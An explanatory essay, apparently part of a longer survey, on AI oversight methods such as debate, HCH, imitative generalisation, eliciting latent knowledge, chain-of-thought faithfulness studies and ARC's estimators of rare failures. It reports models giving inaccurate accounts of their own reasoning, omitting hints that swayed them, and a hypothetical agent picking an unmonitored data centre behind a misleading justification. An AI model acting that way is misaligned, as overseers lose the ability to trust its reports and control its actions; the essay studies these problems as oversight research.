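Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in ways that checking them two at a time may not reveal. For example, if two people each toss a coin, knowing whether the coins match doesn't help you guess either result, but if you also know one result, you can work out the other. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the judge would then have to trust the agent's choice.

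In debate, the parts of an argument combine by deduction. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. The objection is therefore strong against trees that weigh uncertain evidence, including many that people would want for economic policy or medicine, but it has little force against proofs split into steps.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that the small questions still need judgment. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about the next agent, just as they disagree about the agent's safety. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever the parts are easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this holds in alignment research.

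Experiments with people suggest that the benefit of splitting up work varies by task. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini divide difficult questions into parts and answer them, with people helping on the parts where its confidence was lowest. The model then combined the answers. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, by 25 on long reading passages, and by 18 on expert-level exam questions, although each gain was measured on about 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. They suspect that the model divided up the topic of a conversation and left out the question of whether someone in it was lying.

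Shi and colleagues used a similar method on many more questions, with Gemini doing the splitting. The human raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36 to 22 per cent. The raters mostly reviewed answers that the model had already filled in, and their accuracy came to depend more on whether the model was right. Splitting the work this way can raise the average score while making the human check less useful, because people's errors start to match the model's.

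Researchers in other fields often correct misjudgments when a prediction fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they may discover a mistake by deploying a dangerous agent. They suggest testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are already known, to see whether the agents can combine correlated evidence before anyone relies on them to do it. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check, which would leave fewer correlations to account for.

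## Can a tree of human steps recover what a model learned from data?

People can learn things by reasoning step by step, as in a proof, or by generalising from data, as doctors do when they learn much of what they know about eyes by examining them. Barnes and Christiano separate the two because debate is meant to check step-by-step reasoning, not what someone has generalised from data. They think experts have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of far more claims than they could defend, at that level of confidence, to a layperson who checks every step. Experts use sophisticated concepts that shorten their arguments, and they may trust those concepts from experience alone.

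Barnes gave an example from physics in an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Two debaters disagree about how to solve a problem. One says that starting from the conservation of energy usually gives the right answer to problems of this kind. The other says that adding up forces has worked better for them. Both can argue only from the problems they have already tried, so the judge has no steps to follow.

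A learned shortcut of this kind is sound if the pattern behind it also holds in the cases where people use it. Suppose a model has learned from eye scans that a thin cornea often leads to poor healing after laser surgery. A thin cornea has less tissue to spare, so the pattern will probably hold at other hospitals too. Now suppose the clinic that treats the hardest cases uses an old camera that leaves a dark border around every scan. A model could learn to associate dark borders with poor healing, and it would predict well until the clinic bought a new camera. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the sound shortcut from the unsound one.

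### Ramanujan's continued fraction

In a podcast interview, Shah offered the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. Ramanujan answered very difficult problems almost immediately and could say little about how he found the answers. Shah said this "does not sound very decomposable". Harth quotes the interview in *Intuition*, a later post in the series on factored cognition.

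In one of these problems, a street has houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

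An HCH tree can solve this puzzle without insight. The two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so 451 copies can each take one value of *n* and check whether the right-hand side is a square number. Only *n* = 288 works, with *x* = 204. But these copies would not discover that the solutions for all streets come from the continued fraction for √2. Its successive approximations include 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. In every other one, starting with 3/2, the top number is 2*n* + 1 and the bottom number is 2*x*, so 577/408 gives 288 and 204. Someone given this rule could confirm it with algebra much more easily than they could think of it.

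Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, makes the same distinction between checking and discovering. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them, so step-by-step reasoning is clearly enough to verify his work. But Zhu knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and sees no reason why breaking thoughts down into words should reproduce it. That would be a problem if HCH has to "epistemically dominate" other systems, which roughly means having all the knowledge they have. An AI system that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did would have knowledge that the tree overseeing it lacked.

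A reader replied that HCH could take such a system apart, work out why its methods succeed and then reason in the same way. The reader doubted that this would be quick, because the copies might first need a theory of how confident to be in unproved mathematical claims, and the work could grow much faster than the size of the system. Another reader suggested rejecting any computation that the copies can't understand within a fixed budget. This is safer, but it would give up whatever the system has learned that takes longer to explain.

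The tree may not have to reproduce the intuition. If nearly every checked result from some source has turned out to be true, a copy can reasonably conclude that the next one is probably true. This assumes that the source is just as reliable where nobody can check it. The assumption seems fair for Ramanujan. But an AI system could have an equally good record on theorems with known proofs and still give false answers elsewhere, and a tree that used only the record would not detect them.

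Harth replies to Shah that intuition isn't a special kind of thinking. People catch a ball without seeing how their brains predict its path, and they know the answers to simple multiplications without noticing any calculation. On this account, people attribute a result to intuition when they can't explain it afterwards, and stop once they find a proof. Harth treats each hidden computation as a "primitive", a step that feels indivisible to the person who takes it, and holds that Ramanujan's primitives were much more powerful than most people's.

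This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't answer the objection and extends it to ordinary experts. A tree can't split a person's primitives, so it must either work with the ones its copies already have or help them form new ones. New primitives usually come from talent and long practice. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours, which is probably not literally true but would be 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes. The six-level tree from earlier has nearly 28 times as many sessions, but no copy takes part in more than one. If the person in the tree is an expert, the copies start with a good set of primitives, but Harth doubts that the tree could add much to it.

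### Ten thousand patients, one per leaf

Experience partly consists of noticing how often things go together, which a tree can do by counting. Suppose it receives the records of 10,000 patients who had laser surgery. Each leaf gets one record and has to say whether the patient had a thin cornea and whether the eye healed badly. If every copy above the leaves adds up ten replies, the tree has four levels below the root and 11,111 nodes. The copy at the top might end up with these totals:

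| Cornea | Patients | Healed badly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Normal | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |

No one in the tree has ever treated an eye, but the copy at the top now knows that poor healing is more than seven times as common with a thin cornea, which a doctor might learn from years of practice. The copy also knows that, in a group of 2,000 patients, chance would rarely shift the 15 per cent figure by more than 1.6 points in either direction. This tree gives the judge evidence about eyes, whereas a tree that does a network's arithmetic by hand shows only which answer the network gives.

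Counting becomes harder when many features matter at once. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion combinations, and 10,000 patients cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a new patient often has no exact match in the records. The copies then need a rule for combining features. They might assume that each feature multiplies the odds of poor healing by a fixed amount, and estimate those amounts from the records. A person can learn how such a rule works and where it tends to fail. But the copies assume the rule's form instead of learning it from the records, and a network may have learned a better rule.

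The tally also doesn't distinguish thin corneas from dark borders. If the leaves report dark borders, the tree will correctly find that these borders are associated with poor healing. A copy who knows something about cameras will realise that a border on an image can't harm an eye and will ask which clinic took the scan. That suspicion comes from what the copy knew before seeing any records.

Suppose the network relies on a faint texture that no doctor has ever described. It detects the texture by multiplying each of 50,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. A copy can't tell whether the texture is there by looking at the scan, but the copies could compute the sum and count how often a high total goes with poor healing. If 900 patients have a high total and 360 of them healed badly, the judge has a good reason to worry about the next patient with a high total. But no one can say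 what the total measures, so no one can tell whether it is another dark border.

The copies also have to know which sum to do. If a network contains a million sums and each useless one has a one in 1,000 chance of looking predictive, searching them all will turn up about 1,000 false leads. The copies can remove most of the accidental ones by testing them on patients whose records they haven't used yet. This test won't remove the dark border, which predicts poor healing at that clinic as well in fresh records as in old ones.

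Without the records, the people in the tree have nothing to count, and they cannot work out the figure of 15 per cent by reasoning about optics. Debaters who have learned from the records could tell the judge what they found, but the judge would need a way to check it. Barnes described to Filan how such a check might work in principle. A debater states how well a pattern held in each half of the data, and the opponent challenges one of the two figures. If they repeat this on the challenged half each time, 14 rounds are enough to get from 10,000 patients to a single record.

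But to challenge the right half each time, the opponent would have to remember how well the pattern held in every part of the data. An efficient model keeps the pattern and discards those details. Going through all the data again for each such claim would take far too much work. If the data consisted of a billion cases and each took a person 15 minutes, one pass would take 125,000 years of full-time work.

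### Searching for the best notes

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes going through the data once and keeping what it teaches in a form that people can use. Let *D* be a set of past cases, each with an input *x*, such as a scan, and an outcome *y*, such as how well the eye healed. Let *z* be a body of notes, which might contain general rules, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible the notes are before they see any data, which gives prior(*z*). They also judge how likely each outcome would be if the notes were true, which gives *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*). The method searches for the notes that maximise

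log prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the cases in *D*. People then use the winning notes, *z*\*, to predict new cases.

A person never has to think about more than one case at a time. Since people couldn't judge billions of cases, a model learns to predict their judgments during the search. At the end, people apply *z*\* to a random sample of the new cases, and a model learns from their answers how to handle the rest. The method was later called imitative generalisation because the model imitates how people generalise from the notes to new cases, instead of generalising in its own way.

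Barnes explained the benefit with photographs of dogs. In the training photos, every husky stands on snow, but some of the new photos show huskies on grass. The people labelling the photos know about dogs in general but can't name the breeds. One set of notes describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another has a rule to write "husky" whenever there is a lot of snow. Both work equally well on the training photos, so the sum is the same for both, but people find the first description far more plausible. If they give it a prior of one in 100 and the snow rule one in 10,000, it scores 4.6 higher in natural logarithms and is chosen.

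This protection is limited, because the prior counts only once while every photo adds to the sum. Suppose five huskies have their backs to the camera. Someone with the sensible description might give "husky" a probability of only 30 per cent in these photos, while someone with the snow rule would still give it 95 per cent. Each photo then favours the snow rule by about 1.15, and the five together favour it by 5.8, which outweighs the prior. Better notes would also describe huskies from behind, but the search would have to find them.

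Training a network directly also favours some explanations over others. Depending on the method, it may favour small weights or whatever solution is easiest to reach, and Christiano thinks none of these biases comes close to matching what a sensible person would conclude from the data. Barnes was especially worried about mistaken labels. A model that predicts what the labellers will write also reproduces their mistakes, so it can score better than one that describes the world accurately.

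Imitative generalisation would not make the final model safe by itself. In the comments under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that very rarely gives a disastrous answer. If it does so once in 100,000 questions, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 training questions without a disaster, but a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one over the next 100,000. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality, and that developers would need other safeguards against rare failures. He argued that without the kind of knowledge the notes contain, people couldn't even recognise a bad answer.

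### Notes that no one can read in full

A few pages of notes might be enough to describe dog breeds, but Christiano imagined that notes matching what a large network has learned would be the size of a library, perhaps trillions of words. A second model would produce any part on request. A continuous text that long would probably be unworkable, so he preferred a tree. The notes near the top would describe complicated things in terms of slightly simpler ones, and so on down to statements a person could read directly. The whole tree might be exponentially large, but the second model would only have to explain one step at a time.

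People would then need amplification or debate to use the notes. For example, two debaters could argue about what the library implies for a particular patient and quote the few passages that matter. The proposal is meant to supply what trees of reasoning lack, but it depends on them both to apply the notes and to judge whether the notes are plausible. Judging a library is much harder than judging a description of a husky, because small doubts about single claims add up, like mistakes in a long chain of steps. People would also have to work out how claims about related subjects affect one another.

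In a later comment under the post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from such enormous notes. A network's weights already summarise its training data, so he expected *z* to be roughly the size of the weights. He thought *z* would probably also have to resemble them to compete with the network, and he wondered whether he had merely restated the original problem. When Filan interviewed Barnes in 2021, there was still no version of the method that Barnes thought would work. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later explanation of the proposal, calls it an understatement to say that some details remained to be worked out.

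The notes could also be the network itself, with a label on each part, such as "pointed ear detector" or "fluffy fur detector". People could then use the ear detector without being able to describe how to recognise an ear from pixels. But the labels might be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector "husky", the labelled network still fits the training photos perfectly. A real husky detector should respond to ears, fur and tails, so people could catch the mistake by looking at the connections, but only if they understood the network well enough to notice what was missing.

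### Knowledge that no one can check

Christiano hoped that imitative generalisation would solve the problem of "inaccessible information", which he had described a month earlier. A fact is accessible if people can check it, or if a model that predicts things they can check also provides it automatically. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model represents her thoughts in order to predict her words.

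*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there observe the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that accurately predicts their positions far into the future. They can check every prediction by looking at the sky. But they can't learn from good predictions alone whether the network relies on something like gravity.

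Asking the network what it learned may not help. People can reward only answers that seem right to them, so training might produce a model that reports what its predictions depend on, or one that predicts what people will accept. Once a model predicts its trainers well enough, both can earn the same reward. Christiano didn't expect amplification or debate to be enough on their own, because a model will eventually rely on some knowledge that the tree never produces.

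*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines the problem through an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system can predict that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake, so a camera will still show a diamond. People watching the camera would see nothing wrong, even though the system's prediction depends on the theft. ARC wants a way to train the system to report the theft.

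ARC assumes for the sake of argument that amplification and debate work as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants trained this way do science on people's behalf and honestly explain what they find. Even then, ARC worries that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does may take far more resources than training a better version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. People would then either fall behind by insisting on explanations or have to use predictions they didn't understand.

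Imitative generalisation might reduce this disadvantage, because it searches directly for the beliefs that would help people predict best. ARC replies that the best beliefs might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People could use them to predict every pixel of the camera's image and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. In the surgery case, people might be able to predict scans perfectly from the best notes, even if the notes never mentioned a cornea, pain or healing.

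ARC doesn't consider this hopeless. It compares the people to someone who has been given the code for a simulation of our universe. Discovering the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar objects. ARC finds it hard to say how people would know, for any possible model, that they had found the right correspondence.

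The factored cognition hypothesis can be true even if finding the tree is impractical, since it requires only that the tree exist. A model that doesn't represent diamonds or corneas challenges the hypothesis more directly, because there may be no understandable steps from what the model has learned to the question people care about. But ARC rejects a method once it can describe one plausible case where the method fails, so its examples don't show how common such cases would be.

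### Concepts that people can learn

Research on AlphaZero suggests that people can learn at least some of what a network learns. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the numbers the network computes internally for new chess concepts, without knowing in advance what they would be. They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that all four got better at solving positions chosen to illustrate the concepts.

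This result eases the worry about nameless textures, because it shows that a person can sometimes learn to use a concept that nobody had named. But the method selects concepts that are both new and teachable, so the result doesn't measure how much of what AlphaZero learned can't be taught. The grandmasters also had thousands of hours of chess experience, and any gains they made came from generalising from example positions, not from following an argument. For an HCH tree, this supports Harth's suggestion of starting with an expert more than the idea that copies without experience can make up for it by taking more steps.

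Researchers generally believe that a network's concepts don't each have a place of their own, and that one concept may be spread across many neurons, the network's basic computing units. This would make the concepts harder for people to use, because they would have to find a concept before they could name it.

If people could name a single job for each of 90 per cent of a network's neurons, though, the copies could tally how often a named neuron goes with poor healing, and the name would help them spot another dark border. They could also use the labelled network as notes more easily. But in a network with a million neurons, the remaining 10 per cent would be 100,000 neurons, and some of the most useful patterns might depend on them. Even with a good name for every neuron, people would still have to understand what thousands of them do together.

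### When debaters have to learn from the judge

AlphaZero could learn its concepts because the rules of chess determine who won. For many questions about learned knowledge, no such rules settle the answer, and debaters can learn only from the judge's rulings. Lechner and colleagues think the theory of debate should centre on this learning problem. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of problems that are hard for all computers. When a system like AlphaFold appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

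In each round of their model, one debater, the Proposer, answers a question, an opponent responds to the Proposer's arguments, and the judge rules. The debaters see the ruling but never the correct answer, and at first they don't know which arguments the judge will find decisive.

One of their examples repeats the same yes-or-no question in every round. The Proposer has two possible arguments. If it uses the strong one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the opponent says. If it uses the weak one, the judge adopts the opponent's answer. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another pair when it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent agrees with it, the judge rules in its favour, and the Proposer keeps giving the wrong answer for ever.

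The opponent might well agree if developers score it by how often it loses in the worst case. A Proposer with the strong argument could beat the opponent in every round, so the opponent's worst case is the same whatever strategy it uses. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. An opponent scored this way always contradicts the weak argument, and the Proposer finds the right answer and the strong argument after an average of 1.5 losses. But better scoring doesn't solve the problem in general. In another of their examples, debaters who oppose each other under the improved scoring can still give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

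These results assume that the judge never errs. In ordinary online learning, a learner predicts the label for each case and then sees a label. If some of those labels are wrong, the learner's error rate can settle close to the share of wrong labels. In debate, wrong rulings can cause many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues define *d* as the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can't avoid even with a perfect judge. They construct problems in which *k* wrong rulings lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. They also show that cooperating debaters can always keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16*kd*. If *d* is 20 and the constant of proportionality is close to one, a judge who rules wrongly in one round out of 100 could cause wrong answers in about 20. Ought's judges erred far more often than once in 100 on short claims about film reviews, even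 with the relevant quotations in front of them.

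## Must the decomposition follow the reasoning the model actually used?

A judge who has checked every step of a tree may have good reason to believe its conclusion, even if the model reached it in another way. Researchers disagree about whether this difference matters. Some ask only for a sound argument, while others want the steps to be the ones that produced the answer, or want the judge to know everything the model knew. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an accurate account of the model's computation but doesn't need people to be able to read it. Much of this disagreement arises even when a model adds two small numbers.

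### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes instead of the method children learn at school. One route estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

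When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Those steps are correct, but the model hadn't taken them. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, while it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that help.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit route affects the result. The part of the model that adds a final 6 to a final 9 is also active in other settings, such as when the model gives the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The volumes count up from 1959, so the right year is 1995. When the researchers replaced that part with the one that adds two final 9s, the model gave 1998.

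Other models also use unusual methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add them much as one turns the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes an addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that also works with circles.

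Someone who believed Claude's explanation might look for its mistakes in the wrong place. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59 but still gets 32 + 57 right, because there is nothing to carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit goes wrong when its estimate is off by more than five, whether or not there is a carry. If it estimated 32 + 57 as about 95, it would answer 99 instead of 89.

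### Sound steps and real steps

Anthropic also found a case where the written steps matched the internal ones. In a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model's written reasoning used the square root of 64, and the researchers found features (patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept) representing that step. When the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

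A model can also use a step that is wrong. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For the sum 252 + 175, the altered reasoning contained the step 352 + 70 = 822. The model added the remaining 5 and answered 827 instead of 427.

These four cases show what a judge gains from each combination:

| | The steps produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
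|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The square root of 0.64 by way of 64. The judge can trust the answer and has some guide to how the model will handle similar problems. | 36 + 59 by carrying the one. The judge can trust this answer but learns little about how the model will do the next sum. |
| **Unsound** | 252 + 175 by way of 822. The judge can find the error that caused the wrong answer and correct it. | A cosine with no calculation behind it. The judge can reject the argument but still doesn't know where the answer came from. |

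A judge who has only the written steps can often tell whether they support the answer, but not whether the model used them to reach it. Anthropic's researchers had to look inside the model to find that out. In 2025 they needed a few hours to understand what they saw for a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### When any sound argument will do

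Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that favours the correct answer whenever a model can find it efficiently. An argument the model never used can serve that aim, because the aim concerns the answer and not how the model reached it. If honest debaters had to follow their own reasoning, those who rely on instinct couldn't defend many true answers to a layperson.

Mathematics works this way already. Ramanujan's theorems are no less certain because other mathematicians proved them by their own methods.

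A model might represent a problem compactly, in a way that would take an exponentially long argument to spell out in human terms. Barnes and Christiano originally hoped that debaters could explain only the parts of this representation that a judge needed to see. They later called this hope overly optimistic, partly because debaters may be unable to locate the errors in an argument structured differently from their own knowledge.

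Some researchers take a similar view of AI in science. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold. Nobody knows which statistical associations it uses to predict protein shapes, but they seem to work, and people can verify the results. Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason", whether or not people can check the answers.

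### Building the answer out of the steps

Ought wanted to avoid the mismatch by having the system produce its answer through the visible steps, as its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) works through the question of whether to take iron supplements. The system searches for studies and checks whether each one addresses the question, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and combines the rest. If the system really gets its answer this way, a list of the steps accurately describes its reasoning.

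Ought defends this approach by arguing that people often have to trust a result before they can see how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood its plan and its modules, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate steps make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. The researchers gave an Anthropic model of the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 questions from four collections. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model wrote out its thinking in one go and then answered. In the factored version, the model listed subquestions, separate calls answered them (1996 and 2004) without seeing the original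 question, and a final call compared the years. A third version used subquestions but kept everything in one text.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

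If a model relies on its stated reasoning, a mistake in that reasoning should often change the answer. By this measure, ordinary reasoning had little influence on the model's final answer. The last row shows the influence of the user's suggestion, which the model's reasoning never mentioned. Answering the subquestions separately reduced this influence by more than half, but accuracy fell by about four points. The model got 79.7 per cent right when it saw worked examples and gave no reasoning, so the factored version kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning.

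The result is old, comes from one model, and depends on the kind of influence. When the correct option in every worked example was A, none of the three versions changed by more than three points. But the result is direct evidence that the arrangement of the steps can affect how faithful they are.

Separate calls limit the information that each step can use, but a person still can't see how the model works out its answer within a step. Suppose a tree adds up a patient's medical bills, and one leaf has to add 36 and 59. The system uses the leaf's answer, 95, in the total, so the tree matches the system's reasoning down to that leaf. Inside the leaf, the model may still combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Developers could split the leaf into 6 + 9 and 30 + 50, but a model would still answer each of the new leaves by its own method.

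A mismatch between the decomposition and the model's actual reasoning hardly matters for a sum, since a judge can check the total. It matters more if the question at a leaf is whether a trial has a low risk of bias, and the model answers partly from the journal's reputation. Even if the answer is usually right, the tree will give the judge a false impression of how the system assesses trials.

An unreported influence can also enter above the leaves, because the call that writes the subquestions and the call that combines the subanswers both receive the whole question, including any answer the user suggested. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that the combining call can still ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias. They occasionally found sets of subanswers that supported more than one option without discussing which was correct.

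Training can remove any match between the decomposition and the model's actual reasoning. According to Ought, developers could almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its parts together for the final result, but the parts would then lose their separate meanings. A leaf that should count the good trials might learn to answer seven when there are five, because larger numbers lead to summaries that users rate more highly. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but it is trained only to help the program choose good moves. Ought concedes that all neural networks are like this to some extent, so Ought could offer a match between the tree and the system, but not between a leaf and the network inside it.

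### Knowing what the model knows

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's computers recommends moving the backups to a different data centre. It supports the plan with a tree of true claims about cost, speed and legal requirements, but it actually chose this data centre because nobody there monitors the machines.

A sound argument that the plan is good overall would have to address the lack of monitoring, because a plan with a disastrous consequence isn't good overall. In practice, nobody can list every consequence, and judges will accept an argument that covers the usual ones. If the judges knew the agent's reason for choosing the plan, they would know which consequence to look into.

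Barnes and Christiano also want a model to report the consequences it expects from a plan when they are its reason for recommending the plan. They are concerned about harm that a model foresees and knows people would object to, and that people could prevent if they knew what the model knew. A debater could still argue in its own way under this requirement. It could leave out the instinct that led it to a plan as long as it disclosed what it expected to happen.

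With ascription universality, Christiano tries to define what an overseer would need to know. In *Towards formalizing universality*, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any computation it has to oversee. We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but the computation may not be able to answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, someone could watch a chess program's moves, assume it wants to win, and infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, someone could say it knows the number is prime.

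Christiano defines "better informed" from the point of view of a third party. Let 𝔼 be that evaluator's expectations, 𝔼₁ the overseer's, and 𝔼₂ those attributed to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if

𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[*X*] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the overseer puts the risk that an eye will heal badly at 3 per cent and the model puts it at 12. An evaluator who learns both figures should still expect 3 per cent. If the evaluator would rather say 8, then in their view the model has picked up something that the overseer missed.

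No fixed overseer can pass this test against every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation it oversees, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. The result also depends on who applies the test. If Alice judges a debate, Christiano can't regard the debate as universal unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

The definition doesn't require the overseer's steps to match the model's. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one can know everything the model knows about the sum, even if the model adds them differently. But if a model's methods work and nobody has another way to get the same results, the overseer may have to follow the model's methods.

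In one of Christiano's examples, HCH can acquire a program's knowledge by retracing its reasoning. A search through simple programs finds one that predicts past data well using rules of thumb, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If HCH can see the same data, it can follow the program's deductions and confirm that the rules account for the past cases. By Bayes' theorem, the rules are then probably true, so HCH can apply them to the new case as the program does.

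This gets much harder when the program has no rules about people. Christiano imagines one that simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. HCH would have to search for hypotheses that connect the atoms to people before it could learn what the simulation implies about Alice. Christiano thought the success of amplification depended largely on whether HCH is universal, and he didn't expect practical versions of HCH or debate to be universal without further ideas.

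### An account that nobody has to read

ARC's current plan still requires accuracy but no longer relies on human judges who follow the steps. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of the plan. ARC is trying to write programs called mechanistic estimators, which take a description of a network, for instance its weights, and estimate something about its behaviour, such as how often it will do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the network until the estimate was low enough. The program returns a number, so no person has to be able to read the calculation behind it.

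Developers can also estimate how often a network fails by running it many times, but they may never see a very rare failure. Knowing the network's structure could help, as an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three things are true of the network's output. Each is true one time in a million, and developers can tell from the structure that the three are independent. The chance of all three is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could roughly estimate the three separate rates with about three million runs, but they would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe itself.

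The calculation fails if the three things have a common cause. If a single hidden trigger produced all three one time in a million, the true risk would be a trillion times the estimate. Winer makes this point more generally. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but inspecting neurons one at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because deception depends on how the parts interact. The analysis therefore needs pieces that are simple and can't "conspire".

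The same condition applies to trees of human steps. Someone inspecting the steps one at a time would not notice the kind of program with its own goals that Yudkowsky worried about, especially if the people in the tree were doing a network's arithmetic by hand.

ARC's estimators are still far from handling models like Claude. According to Winer, the best results so far include an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, but its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC hopes to detect this structure as training adds it. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months mainly on advancing it.

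### What models leave out

A developer could learn a model's reasons with much less work by reading what the model writes before it answers, provided that writing reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether it does by slipping hints into exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. It did 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent of the time for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

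R1 did better in other tests. One cue in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* was a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. R1 described this cue's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it switched to D, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models. When a hint swayed its answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Overall, models acknowledged following a user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases, but acknowledged sticking with an answer given earlier in the conversation in only 35.5 per cent.

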